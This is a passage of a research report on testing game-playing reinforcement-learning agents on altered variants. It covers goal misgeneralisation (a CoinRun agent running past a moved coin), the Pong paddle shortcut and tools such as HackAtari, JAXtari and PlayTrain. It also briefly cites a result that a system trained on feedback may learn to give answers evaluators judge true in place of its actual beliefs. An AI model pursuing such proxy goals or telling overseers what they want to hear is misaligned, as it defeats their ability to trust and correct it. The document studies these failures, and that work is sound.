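# How agents trained on one game behave when opponents, resources and penalties change

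## Training an agent on one game and testing it on a changed one

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it according to the results. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the agent's problem as learning behaviour "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". That environment is often a game, and trained agents now outscore people on many games. But a high score only shows that the agent plays well under the conditions it was trained in. If the opponent changes, resources become scarcer or a previously harmless action is penalised, the agent may play very badly. It may also play skilfully towards a goal its designers never wanted, which is sometimes worse.

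### How an agent learns a game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to study this kind of training. A character starts at the far left, and a single coin sits at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. Play ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

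At each time step the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as stepping right or jumping. The game then produces the next picture and a number called the reward. In CoinRun the reward is zero except on the step when the character touches the coin. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. For most of the agents described below, the policy is a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs a preference among the available actions.

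One complete play is an episode, and the total reward an agent collects in it is the return. Training methods usually count later rewards for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 (0.999 in the CoinRun experiments). If the coin is worth 10, an agent that reaches it at step 50 earns a return of about 9.5, and one that takes until step 500 earns about 6.1, so discounting favours speed. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The sum is an expected value because both the game and the policy can involve chance.

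The network starts out untrained, so at first the character jumps about aimlessly and usually dies with a return of zero. Occasionally it reaches the coin by chance. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to a good return more probable, and then the agent plays again. This continues for 256 million time steps in the basic CoinRun runs, which used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that will come up often. The network receives only images and rewards, with no description of the aim, so training reinforces any policy that earns high rewards.

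### Why games, and why the same game twice

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the use of games in artificial intelligence from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) added video games to this list, presenting a single network design that learned to play seven Atari games from raw pixels.

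Researchers use games largely for practical reasons. A game records its own score, and a computer can run it much faster than a person can play it. An Atari emulator reaches 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the normal speed. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) also argue in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that commercial games are varied enough to test general ability and interesting enough to stand in for problems people might meet in practice. They add that independent designers made the games, so researchers cannot have shaped them to suit their own methods.

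For a long time, researchers tested an agent on the same game it had trained on, often on the same levels. Elsewhere in machine learning this would count as a mistake, since researchers usually test a program on data it has not seen. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) draw this contrast in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and warn that the habit probably leads researchers to overrate their agents.

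Early Atari research tested agents on the same game they had trained on partly because it asked whether one learning method could cope with many games. Bellemare and colleagues separated training from testing by game, tuning their methods on five games and then trying them on fifty others. On each of the fifty, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. This is a fair test of a learning method, but it cannot show whether an agent that has mastered Space Invaders would cope with an altered version. Changing a game's rules was also difficult because the source code of the Atari games is proprietary, an obstacle that Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) had to work around in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

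Criticism grew in the late 2010s. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, pointed out that the Atari games, as researchers then ran them, contained no randomness, so an agent could score well by memorising one good sequence of joystick moves. They also noted that in some games an agent can collect many points from a repeating loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced a benchmark with separate training and test levels from Sonic the Hedgehog, criticised the field for tending to "train on the test set".

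### The games that recur

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into reinforcement-learning problems. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and receives the change in score as its reward. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still call it the most-used benchmark in the field. They rewrote the games so that researchers can edit the rules directly.

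*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each soldier on one side is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings, while a hand-written script that comes with the game commands the enemy army. The measure of success is the share of battles won. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents could win many of the original battles while observing little more than the time, so it presents a successor with random teams and starting positions.

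*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presents Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games, including CoinRun, in which a program generates levels on demand. Each level has its own layout, objects and starting state. To measure how well learning carries over, researchers typically train an agent on 500 levels of a game and test it on the full range.

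*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presents Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with a new two-dimensional world in every episode. The player must find food and water, sleep, fend off monsters, gather materials and make tools. The player earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for every point of health lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered.

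### Changing the game

A variant is a copy of the training game with changed rules, objects, rewards or opponents. A new Procgen level is not a variant, because the same generator produces it under the same rules. This report covers changes to opponents, resources and penalties.

The first change is a stronger or different opponent. An agent that trains only against SMAC's scripted enemy may learn to beat that script without learning much about the game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *StarCraft+* that agents train and test against identical enemy behaviour, which lets them win by exploiting the script's particular weaknesses.

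Designers can also change the supply of resources. A Monopoly player who buys every property she lands on may do well with the usual starting money but go bankrupt with half of it. Designers could similarly reduce the number of cows or lakes in Crafter. Shifting the balance between two resources can also be enough, even if neither becomes scarce, when it means that hoarding one of them no longer helps.

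Adding a penalty can change the best way to play. If a quiz starts deducting points for wrong answers, for example, a player who always guessed should sometimes leave a blank. Delfosse and colleagues give an example from the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo fights off monkeys on the way to her joey. A variant can penalize the agent for punching. But an agent that sees only the screen isn't told about the new rule. Unless the penalty has some visible effect, a policy that has stopped learning will act exactly as it did before, and any fall in its score will come only from the change in scoring.

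A zero-shot test is a test on a variant of the game with no further training on that variant. Kirk and colleagues define it strictly, ruling out any data from the test setting as well as any practice in it. The Sonic benchmark, by contrast, allowed a million time steps of practice on the test levels, as Cobbe and colleagues report in the CoinRun paper. Both kinds of test are useful, but practice on the variant makes it harder to tell what the agent learned from the original training, because it changes the agent's policy.

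### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong thing

In ordinary training levels of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end require the same behaviour and earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant with the coin in another reachable spot to distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent that dies on an obstacle or gets stuck shows a capability failure, meaning it has lost the skill to act effectively in the variant. An agent that clears every obstacle but runs past the coin to the far wall shows goal misgeneralisation. It is still skilled, but it pursues a proxy objective, a goal that earned nearly the same return in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

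An agent's learned objective here means the goal that best describes what its behaviour brings about. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explicitly does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue it. It does require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If the agent could not have fetched the moved coin, the result would count as a capability failure instead.

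The score alone is not enough to tell which failure has occurred. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so an agent that dies early and one that runs past the coin both score zero. A score may also fall because the variant is harder than the original game. Blüml and colleagues therefore prefer simplifications, which are variants that people who know the original game play at least as well as before. If an agent's score falls on a simplification, difficulty is an unlikely cause, but someone still has to watch the agent to tell which of the two failures occurred.

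An agent that stays skilled but pursues the wrong goal can score much worse than one that loses its skill. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and scored near zero. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and collected repeated penalties, so its score fell far below zero.

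Either failure may come from a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what makes that action right. The standard example is Pong, the Atari version of table tennis. The game moves the enemy paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to rely on the enemy paddle's position, and their moves are correct as long as the enemy behaves as usual. Blüml and colleagues describe this as "the right actions for the wrong reasons". The shortcut is hard to detect from outside. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network's choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, and researchers discovered the dependence on the enemy only when they hid it or changed how it moved.

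Blüml and colleagues call such policies misaligned, but in this report's terms, a Pong agent that misses the ball once the enemy paddle stands still has suffered a capability failure, since it no longer returns the ball and does not seem to do anything else well. The CoinRun agent also relied on a regularity, the coin's fixed place at the end of the level, but that regularity determined where the agent went, and the agent kept all the skill it needed to get there.

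## When a changed game can reveal what an agent learned to pursue

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and found that their agent ran to the right instead of pursuing the coin. Many other changes would not have revealed this. If they had added obstacles and left the coin at the far wall, an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the wall would have taken the same route, died in the same places and scored the same. A tester can work out in advance whether a change can distinguish between two objectives, and for a small game this takes only arithmetic.

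### Twelve bushes

In an invented game, a field has 12 bushes, and the agent has time to visit 6 of them. In training, every bush holds a berry worth 1 point, and the designers want the agent to collect berries. One agent, the berry-seeker, goes to bushes that have berries, while another, the bush-visitor, goes to any bush. Both earn 6 points in training, so nobody watching them there could tell them apart. The table gives their average scores in training and in three variants of the game, which they play without further training.

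| Version of the game | Berry-seeker | Bush-visitor | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: all 12 bushes hold berries | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 of the bushes are visibly bare | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| All hold berries, but 6 have thorns that cost 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A faster rival halves the number of visits | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two agents differ only in how they treat bare bushes. The berry-seeker skips them and still earns 6, while the bush-visitor on average wastes half its visits on them.

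The thorns cause the largest fall in score. On average, each agent visits three thorny bushes, for a net loss of 1 per bush, and three harmless ones, for a gain of 1 per bush. Both average 0, the same as if they had stood still. But the fall doesn't show which of the two objectives an agent has, because neither agent ever had a reason to avoid thorns.

With the faster rival, each agent makes three visits and collects three berries, the most now possible. The bush-visitor's score falls from 6 to 3, as it does with the bare bushes, so the score alone would again mislead a tester.

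Changes in difficulty, resources and penalties therefore test different things. The rival tests how well an agent copes under pressure, and the thorns test whether it avoids a harm it never met in training. The bare bushes test which of two things the agent pursues when the two no longer appear together.

Whatever the type of change, a variant can separate the two agents only if their objectives call for different behaviour in it. If a designer makes resources scarce by removing eight bushes and leaving four full ones, both agents earn 4 and the test reveals nothing. If a rival strips six bushes before the agent arrives but doesn't slow it down, the change of opponent separates the agents just as the bare bushes did. A penalty of 1 point for each visit to a bare bush can also help, because the berry-seeker still earns 6 while the bush-visitor drops to 0. This widens the gap between their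 scores without changing how either agent behaves. Competing objectives also call for different behaviour in the keys-and-chests maze of Langosco and colleagues, where keys go from scarce to plentiful.

### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. The definition starts with a family of levels that share the same possible states and actions but differ in how play starts and in what each action leads to. A field with a faster rival therefore counts as another level of the same game.

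In this example, the intended reward function R counts berries, and the proxy reward function R̃ counts bushes visited. The value V(π, θ) is the expected return under R of a policy π in a level θ.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best by the proxy reward is also best by the intended reward. The training field is an example, since any six bushes yield six berries. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best by the proxy reward satisfies

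best possible V in θ − V(π, θ) > C

where C is a number, zero or more, that sets how large a shortfall has to be before it counts. With six bare bushes, the unluckiest bush-visitor calls at all six and earns 0, while the best possible score is 6. The field is therefore C-distinguishing for every C below 6.

The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", and "possibly" matters in practice because some policies that are best by the proxy may also do well by the intended reward. A bush-visitor that picks bushes at random will choose exactly the six full ones about once in 924 plays, which is rare enough to ignore. But a bush-visitor that always starts with the nearest bushes would earn a perfect 6 every time if the bare ones were at the far end, so a careful tester would shuffle the bushes.

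If C is zero, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but with a larger C, some levels are neither. For instance, with a single bare bush, the worst a bush-visitor can do is 5, so the level is neither non-distinguishing nor 2-distinguishing. The definition considers only whether pursuing the proxy reduces intended reward, not whether pursuing the intended goal reduces proxy reward, because a level where the proxy loses no intended reward provides no training signal against it.

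New penalties don't fit this scheme well, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep R the same in training and afterwards, and a new penalty changes R. Under the new scoring, the thorny field counts as distinguishing, since a bush-visitor could lose 6 points where the best policy gains 6. But the berry-seeker can do just as badly, so the thorns only distinguish both agents from a hypothetical third that collects berries without getting hurt. A designer could reply that the aim was always to collect berries without injury. In that case, the berry-seeker was also pursuing a proxy, and the training field could not have shown it.

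### When training lets the proxy through

In practice, an agent trains on one mixture of levels and then meets a different mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as a rise in the probability that a randomly drawn level is C-distinguishing, from α in training to β afterward. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely encounters levels where the two objectives favor different behavior until it is in use.

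They prove that ordinary training can then accept the wrong objective. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy as well as possible everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others. Those other levels make up a fraction α of the total, so the policy's average loss is at most α, and training can accept it if α is no larger than ε. After training, some policy of this kind falls short of the best intended return by more than βC.

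Suppose one training field in a hundred in the berry game has six bare bushes. The bush-visitor averages 5.97 out of 6 in training, which most designers would be happy with. If every field had six bare bushes, it would average 3.

The theorem shows only that training could accept such a policy. Whether it will depends on what the learning algorithm finds easiest to learn, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues make no assumption about that. (Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which belongs with the effects of training history.)

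If α is exactly zero, better feedback doesn't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for systems that answer questions. A system might learn to report what it believes, or to give the answers that a human evaluator would judge true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both earn the same reward. The paper concludes that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

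### How many changes it takes

A tester who suspects that an agent learned to pursue one particular proxy needs only one well-chosen variant of the game to check. Testing is harder when nobody knows which proxies the agent might have learned. Researchers call the general problem of inferring a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes the ambiguity about an agent's rewards that experiments can remove from the ambiguity that they can't. No experiment can determine the scale of the rewards, such as whether the agent counts them in dollars or cents, but this hardly matters. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent might do anything.

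Changing the environment resolves the rest of the ambiguity. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, y must be worth something to it, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

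Amin and Singh also show that an experimenter who can freely change the rules of movement can learn how much an agent values each state, using a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the most valued state is left. The same procedure finds the least valued state. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent's choice flips, which gives the value of that state.

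Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where the most valuable square was worth 10. Working from a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5. By contrast, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that behaviour in two suitably different environments is typically enough to identify an agent's reward, if its choices are random to a known degree.

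All of these results rest on the strong assumption that the agent acts well, by its own reward, in every environment the experimenter builds. A person moved to a new maze might work out a new route, but a network that has stopped learning may fail there. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that any policy can come from many pairings of a reward with a way of planning, and that observing the agent in more environments does not identify the right pair. Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify it either.

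An agent that visits bare bushes may be pursuing bushes competently, or it may be pursuing berries but be unable to tell a full bush from a bare one because it never saw a bare one in training. Its route and score would be the same in both cases. Only the first case counts as goal misgeneralisation, so researchers have to establish whether the agent could have told the bushes apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for language models, whose consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. It proposes examining their internal representations as well as their actions. In the berry game, researchers could check whether the network's internal activity differs between full and bare bushes.

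### Agent or device?

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for telling goal misgeneralisation from a capability failure. The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which examines when it makes sense to describe a system by its goals. A falling stone is easier to predict from the laws of physics than from a desire to reach the ground. For a program that plays Go well, "it is trying to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its millions of numerical settings. A thermostat is an intermediate case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

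The test compares two explanations of an observed path τ, the sequence of states and actions in one play. An agent, in this test, is a system that pursues some goal. A device just follows a fixed rule that links what it senses to what it does. The tester draws up a list of possible goals and a list of possible rules, gives each entry a weight, and calculates how probable the path is under each list:

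p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of (weight of R) × (probability of τ if the system pursues R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of (weight of d) × (probability of τ if the system follows d)

If the agent and device explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). Langosco and colleagues say that a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the changed environment is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average. The same calculation shows which of the listed goals best explains the path.

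One experiment tried a test for whether a policy is an agent in a 20-by-20 grid, using paths that imitated different kinds of failure. One policy always took the shortest path to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. Another had one fixed route. From a new starting point it moved at random, and it followed the route only if it happened to cross it. The test gave the first policy a 0.9999 probability of being an agent and the second 0.07. A policy that always found the real goal also scored 0.9999, so low reward is needed to distinguish misgeneralisation from success. The paths came from hand-written rules, not trained networks, so the experiment shows that the test can sort clear cases but not how it would do on less clear ones.

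The tester makes several choices that can change the result, including which goals to list. Langosco and colleagues gave equal weight to every accessible square in the grid, plus the real goal. Orseau and colleagues listed only four goals, each a coloured balloon. When a system in their grid moved along the walls, turning whenever it met one, the test firmly classed it as a device. They remark that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but the test could not consider that explanation because avoiding walls was not on the list.

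The list of rules matters just as much. In the grid experiment of Langosco and colleagues, a device could sense only the type of square in front of it, in the direction of its last move, which makes devices poor at explaining long, direct routes. If a tester let devices in the berry game sense the direction of the nearest bush, the rule "Step towards the nearest unvisited bush" would predict the bush-visitor's path about as well as the goal of visiting bushes does. The test would come out near even, although the agent had not changed.

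The tester must also decide how often a goal-seeking agent may make mistakes. Langosco and colleagues let it take a wrong step with some fixed probability and averaged over all such probabilities. Finally, the tester must define a low reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues leave this undefined, and suggest comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the bush-visitor still does some good among the bare bushes, where it gets 3 berries instead of none, but among the thorns it does no better than having no agent at all.

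Langosco and colleagues admit that useful weights for the goals are generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large games. They also say that systems of several agents don't fit the scheme naturally, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to change the opponent. For CoinRun, they named a plausible proxy objective and watched what the agent did instead of running the calculation.

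### What if the agent has no objective?

A trained network may be a large bundle of reflexes without anything that deserves to be called a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, such a measurement describes how well a system fits the tester's model rather than a property of the system itself.

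One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. The agent that visits bushes might be pursuing bushes, green things or the nearest large object. Each new variant of the game can rule out some of these descriptions, but finer ones always remain.

Finding a goal that fits an agent's behaviour is also too easy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that any policy maximises some reward, such as a reward for doing exactly what the policy does. Their own measure avoids this by considering only goals about chosen outcomes, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese, and not goals about actions. It measures how much better the goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. A mouse choosing between left and right scores 0.19 if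 it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always does.

Difficulty also affects this measure, which the berry table does not show. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four and measured policies that played perfectly. The scores for pursuing the target fell as it grew, because more policies can do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. Making a game harder can therefore strengthen the evidence that an agent pursues a goal, even when it cannot show which of two goals the agent pursues. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a similar approach, comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one of which favours goal-seeking more than the other.

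Looking inside the network may not reveal what the agent learned to pursue, either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which shows that a network's goal need not be obvious from its weights. The result is fairly weak evidence against looking inside networks in general, since these were tiny and other methods examine a network's activity instead of its weights.

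The objection has less force against a learned objective, which is only a description of behaviour. The description is worth having if it predicts what the agent will do in situations that played no part in choosing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar way to tell true goals from spurious ones: a true goal should go on predicting behaviour when conditions change. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching how behaviour unfolds in simulations under varying constraints, which is close to what testing on variants involves. (How consistent an agent's preferences are is a separate measurement, taken up with training history.)

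After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent might still have been running either to the right or to the end wall. They made the wall permeable so that these two descriptions would predict different behaviour. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so "runs to the right" correctly predicted its behaviour in a situation it had never met. If no short description passes a check like this, a tester should report what the agent did in each variant without assigning it an objective.

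## How variants of a game are built and checked

Researchers could make CoinRun's end wall permeable because they had the game's source code. Atari researchers have mostly lacked source code. For a long time they could change only what the original designers had left adjustable. Later they learned to alter whatever a running game keeps in memory, and they have only recently been able to edit the rules themselves. Being able to change more of a game also makes it easier to build a variant that doesn't test what its designer thinks it tests, so variants need checking.

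### The original switches

The Atari 2600 had switches for choosing a game mode and a difficulty level, and the Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers set both for the games that offer them. In Berzerk, where the player fights robots in a maze, some modes add Evil Otto, an enemy the player cannot destroy and has to outrun.

Professional designers made the built-in modes for human players, so the modes are usually playable. But a researcher can't choose what each mode changes, and the designers weren't trying to separate a goal from a cue that happens to go with it. Blüml and colleagues also note that the modes make some games more difficult, which makes a fall in an agent's score hard to interpret.

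### Overwriting the game's memory

An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold details such as the positions, colours and speeds of a game's objects. Software that imitates the console can read and change every byte. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build variants without changing the game's program, starting from earlier work that mapped what each memory cell holds. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Writing 0 into all the colour cells turns every car black, and writing the same number into all the movement cells makes the cars drive in columns.

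HackAtari can apply a change at every step, such as holding an object still, or only when a new game starts, such as moving the player's starting point. It can also replace the reward without changing the game's memory. The collection grew from 50 variants in 2024 to more than 224 by 2025, covering over 33 games.

One of these variants tests the Pong shortcut, in which agents judge the ball's height from the enemy paddle. Pong stores the enemy paddle's position in two cells, 21 and 50. Changing cell 50 achieves nothing, because the game ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step. Changing cell 21 does move the paddle. Blüml and colleagues then make the enemy stand still as follows:

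1. At each step, HackAtari reads the cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. A positive number means that the ball is travelling towards the agent.
2. If the number is positive, HackAtari copies the enemy paddle's previous position back into memory, which undoes any move the game has just made.
3. If the number is not positive, HackAtari leaves the memory alone and the enemy moves as usual.

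Suppose the enemy hits the ball at height 100 and the ball then drifts to 102, 104 and 106. In the ordinary game, the paddle would follow it. In the variant, the game moves the paddle to 102 and HackAtari puts it back at 100, and the same thing happens at every step until the agent returns the ball. The speed then turns negative, and the enemy is free to chase the ball again. (The 2024 version worked out the ball's direction by comparing its position at two successive steps, and restored the position the enemy had when it touched the ball.)

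The variant changes only how the enemy moves while the ball is flying towards the agent, which is when the agent has to decide where to go. During that time, the height of the enemy's paddle no longer follows the height of the ball. The ball moves as before and the enemy still defends its own side, so a player who watches the ball is at no disadvantage.

But HackAtari can only change what a game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, the positions of the ladders are fixed in the program, so HackAtari can't move them. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues describe HackAtari's changes as mostly cancelling parts of a game, such as the arrival of monkeys. These changes are useful for simplifying a game, since removing a danger usually makes it easier, but they are less useful for a test that needs a new object or rule.

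### Rewriting the game

JAXtari, from October 2026, avoids the problem by rewriting the games from scratch in Python using JAX, a library for running numerical code on graphics processors. It supports 45 games so far, compared with the 57 that Atari researchers typically use. A designer can now move Kangaroo's ladders, add a fourth one or swap the pictures of objects.

A designer can modify a game in two ways, and either can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo. An internal modification changes the rules before JAX translates the game's code into a fast program. To remove the monkeys, the designer replaces the function that controls them with one that does nothing. A post-step modification lets the original rules run and then edits the result after every step, in this case by marking the monkeys as inactive.

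Internal modifications suit changes to basic rules such as gravity, enemy speed or collisions, and they run faster because they become part of the translated program. Post-step modifications are useful for moving an object, hiding a variable or ending the game early, because the designer doesn't have to rewrite the rules. But they take effect after the original rules have run, so the designer has to make sure no unwanted effects remain, such as points already awarded.

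Existing modifications include changes to opponents, resources and penalties. One speeds up the opponent in Tennis. Another makes the spaceship in Gravitar burn fuel five times as fast, and a third deducts 500 points in Bank Heist when the player blows up a police car. Designers can also combine modifications.

JAXtari is fast because it runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a single graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues report at least a million steps a second across their 15 test games, while the faster of two rival systems that run the original games reached at most 360,000. An agent that learns from pixels completes 100 million training steps in 32 minutes on average and always in under an hour. An agent that receives a list of objects and their positions takes about 8 minutes on average, though the paper gives two different upper limits, 12 minutes and 17. This speed makes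 it practical to train a new agent on each variant, which is one of the best ways to check the variant.

A rewritten game may differ from the original, so Delfosse and colleagues had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and another compare those rules with the new code. People then played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo from 15 blocks and loses a block each time they reverse the direction of the ice underfoot. The second model found code that let the player reverse the ice without losing a block once the igloo was complete. The compiled rules did not mention this exception, so it looked like a mistake, but human players confirmed that the original game has it too.

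Small differences in timing and collisions may remain between an original game and its JAXtari version, and Delfosse and colleagues warn against expecting a trained agent to carry over directly from one to the other. An agent trained on the original Kangaroo might therefore fail on a JAXtari variant only because the implementation differs. To avoid this, researchers need to train the agent on JAXtari's unmodified Kangaroo first.

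### Asking a language model for a variant

In *PlayTrain* (September 2026), Truong, Ying and colleagues automate most of the work of programming a game. Their system uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a whole game as a single JavaScript file, which a person can play in a browser and an agent can train on. They used it to copy 8 Atari games and 16 Procgen games.

To make a variant, the designer describes the change in ordinary language. The software splits the game's code into functions, and the language model picks which ones to edit and explains its choice. A second request produces the edits. The paper's four variants each took 2 to 11 minutes and cost 7 to 36 cents.

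Truong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variant. Parametric variants change quantities, such as gravity or the number of enemies. One example is a version of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. This version has three balls and smaller bricks, and a lost ball never comes back. Structural variants change the layout of the world, for example by replacing the pyramid of cubes that the player hops across in Q\*bert with a much larger flat map. Visual variants change only how a game looks. One sets Frostbite in a jungle.

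These examples show what the tool can do, but they would be poor tests of what an agent had learned. The Breakout variant changes at least three things at once, so a lower score wouldn't show which one caused it. In another variant, which Truong and colleagues class as structural, Flappy Bird's bird has to drop through a hoop instead of flying through gaps between obstacles. An agent that kept looking for gaps would only be doing what its training had rewarded.

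PlayTrain runs four automatic checks on each game:

- The game works with standard training software.
- Two copies given the same starting seed (the number that fixes a game's random events) and the same actions produce identical pictures.
- The pictures have the right format, are not blank and change within 30 steps.
- The reward equals the change in score, and the game reports how each episode ended.

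These checks catch broken games, but not variants that change the wrong thing. The jungle version of Frostbite is supposed to play exactly like the arctic one, yet making it involved changing about 300 lines of code. If the language model had accidentally made the ice move faster, the variant would still pass. A tester could catch that by playing the same actions in both versions and comparing the positions of every object. Similarly, when Truong and colleagues translated Craftax-Classic, a fast remake of Crafter, into JavaScript, they ran the translation alongside the older code and compared the two games' internal states. They also say that evaluating a new game definitively still requires people to play it.

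### Did the change take effect?

A designer can change a setting that turns out to do nothing, as with cell 50 in Pong. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) reports a more serious case in SMAC, the set of StarCraft battles. SMAC's creators had said that StarCraft II's built-in computer player, set to its "very difficult" level, controlled the enemy army. Michalski and colleagues doubted this because the enemy's behaviour looked so simple.

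In three of the battles, researchers had agents choose their actions at random, kept the random seed fixed, and switched the computer player between difficulty levels. The enemy behaved exactly the same way every time, and the agents' rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. The results were also the same when the researchers removed the computer player altogether.

They concluded that the computer player never gives the enemy soldiers any orders. The soldiers' only instruction, from a script in each map file, is to march to a certain point, usually where the agents start, and attack anything they meet on the way. The opponent is therefore the same at every difficulty level. Anyone who trained agents at one level and tested them at another would have seen no drop in score, and might have mistaken this for evidence that the agents could handle stronger opponents.

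The method is cheap and works for other games too. With the seed fixed, random agents choose the same actions as long as the game offers them the same options, so any difference in the rewards has to come from the changed setting. It doesn't require a trained agent, and a tester could run it on every new variant before doing anything else. Michalski and colleagues also built a simplified copy of SMAC that keeps the properties of each soldier and battle in readable text files, which makes it easier to change an opponent and to see what has changed. (Tests against other scripted opponents come later.)

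### Is the variant fair?

After confirming that a change has taken effect, a tester still needs to know how hard the variant is, because an agent's low score shows very little about the agent if nobody can score well.

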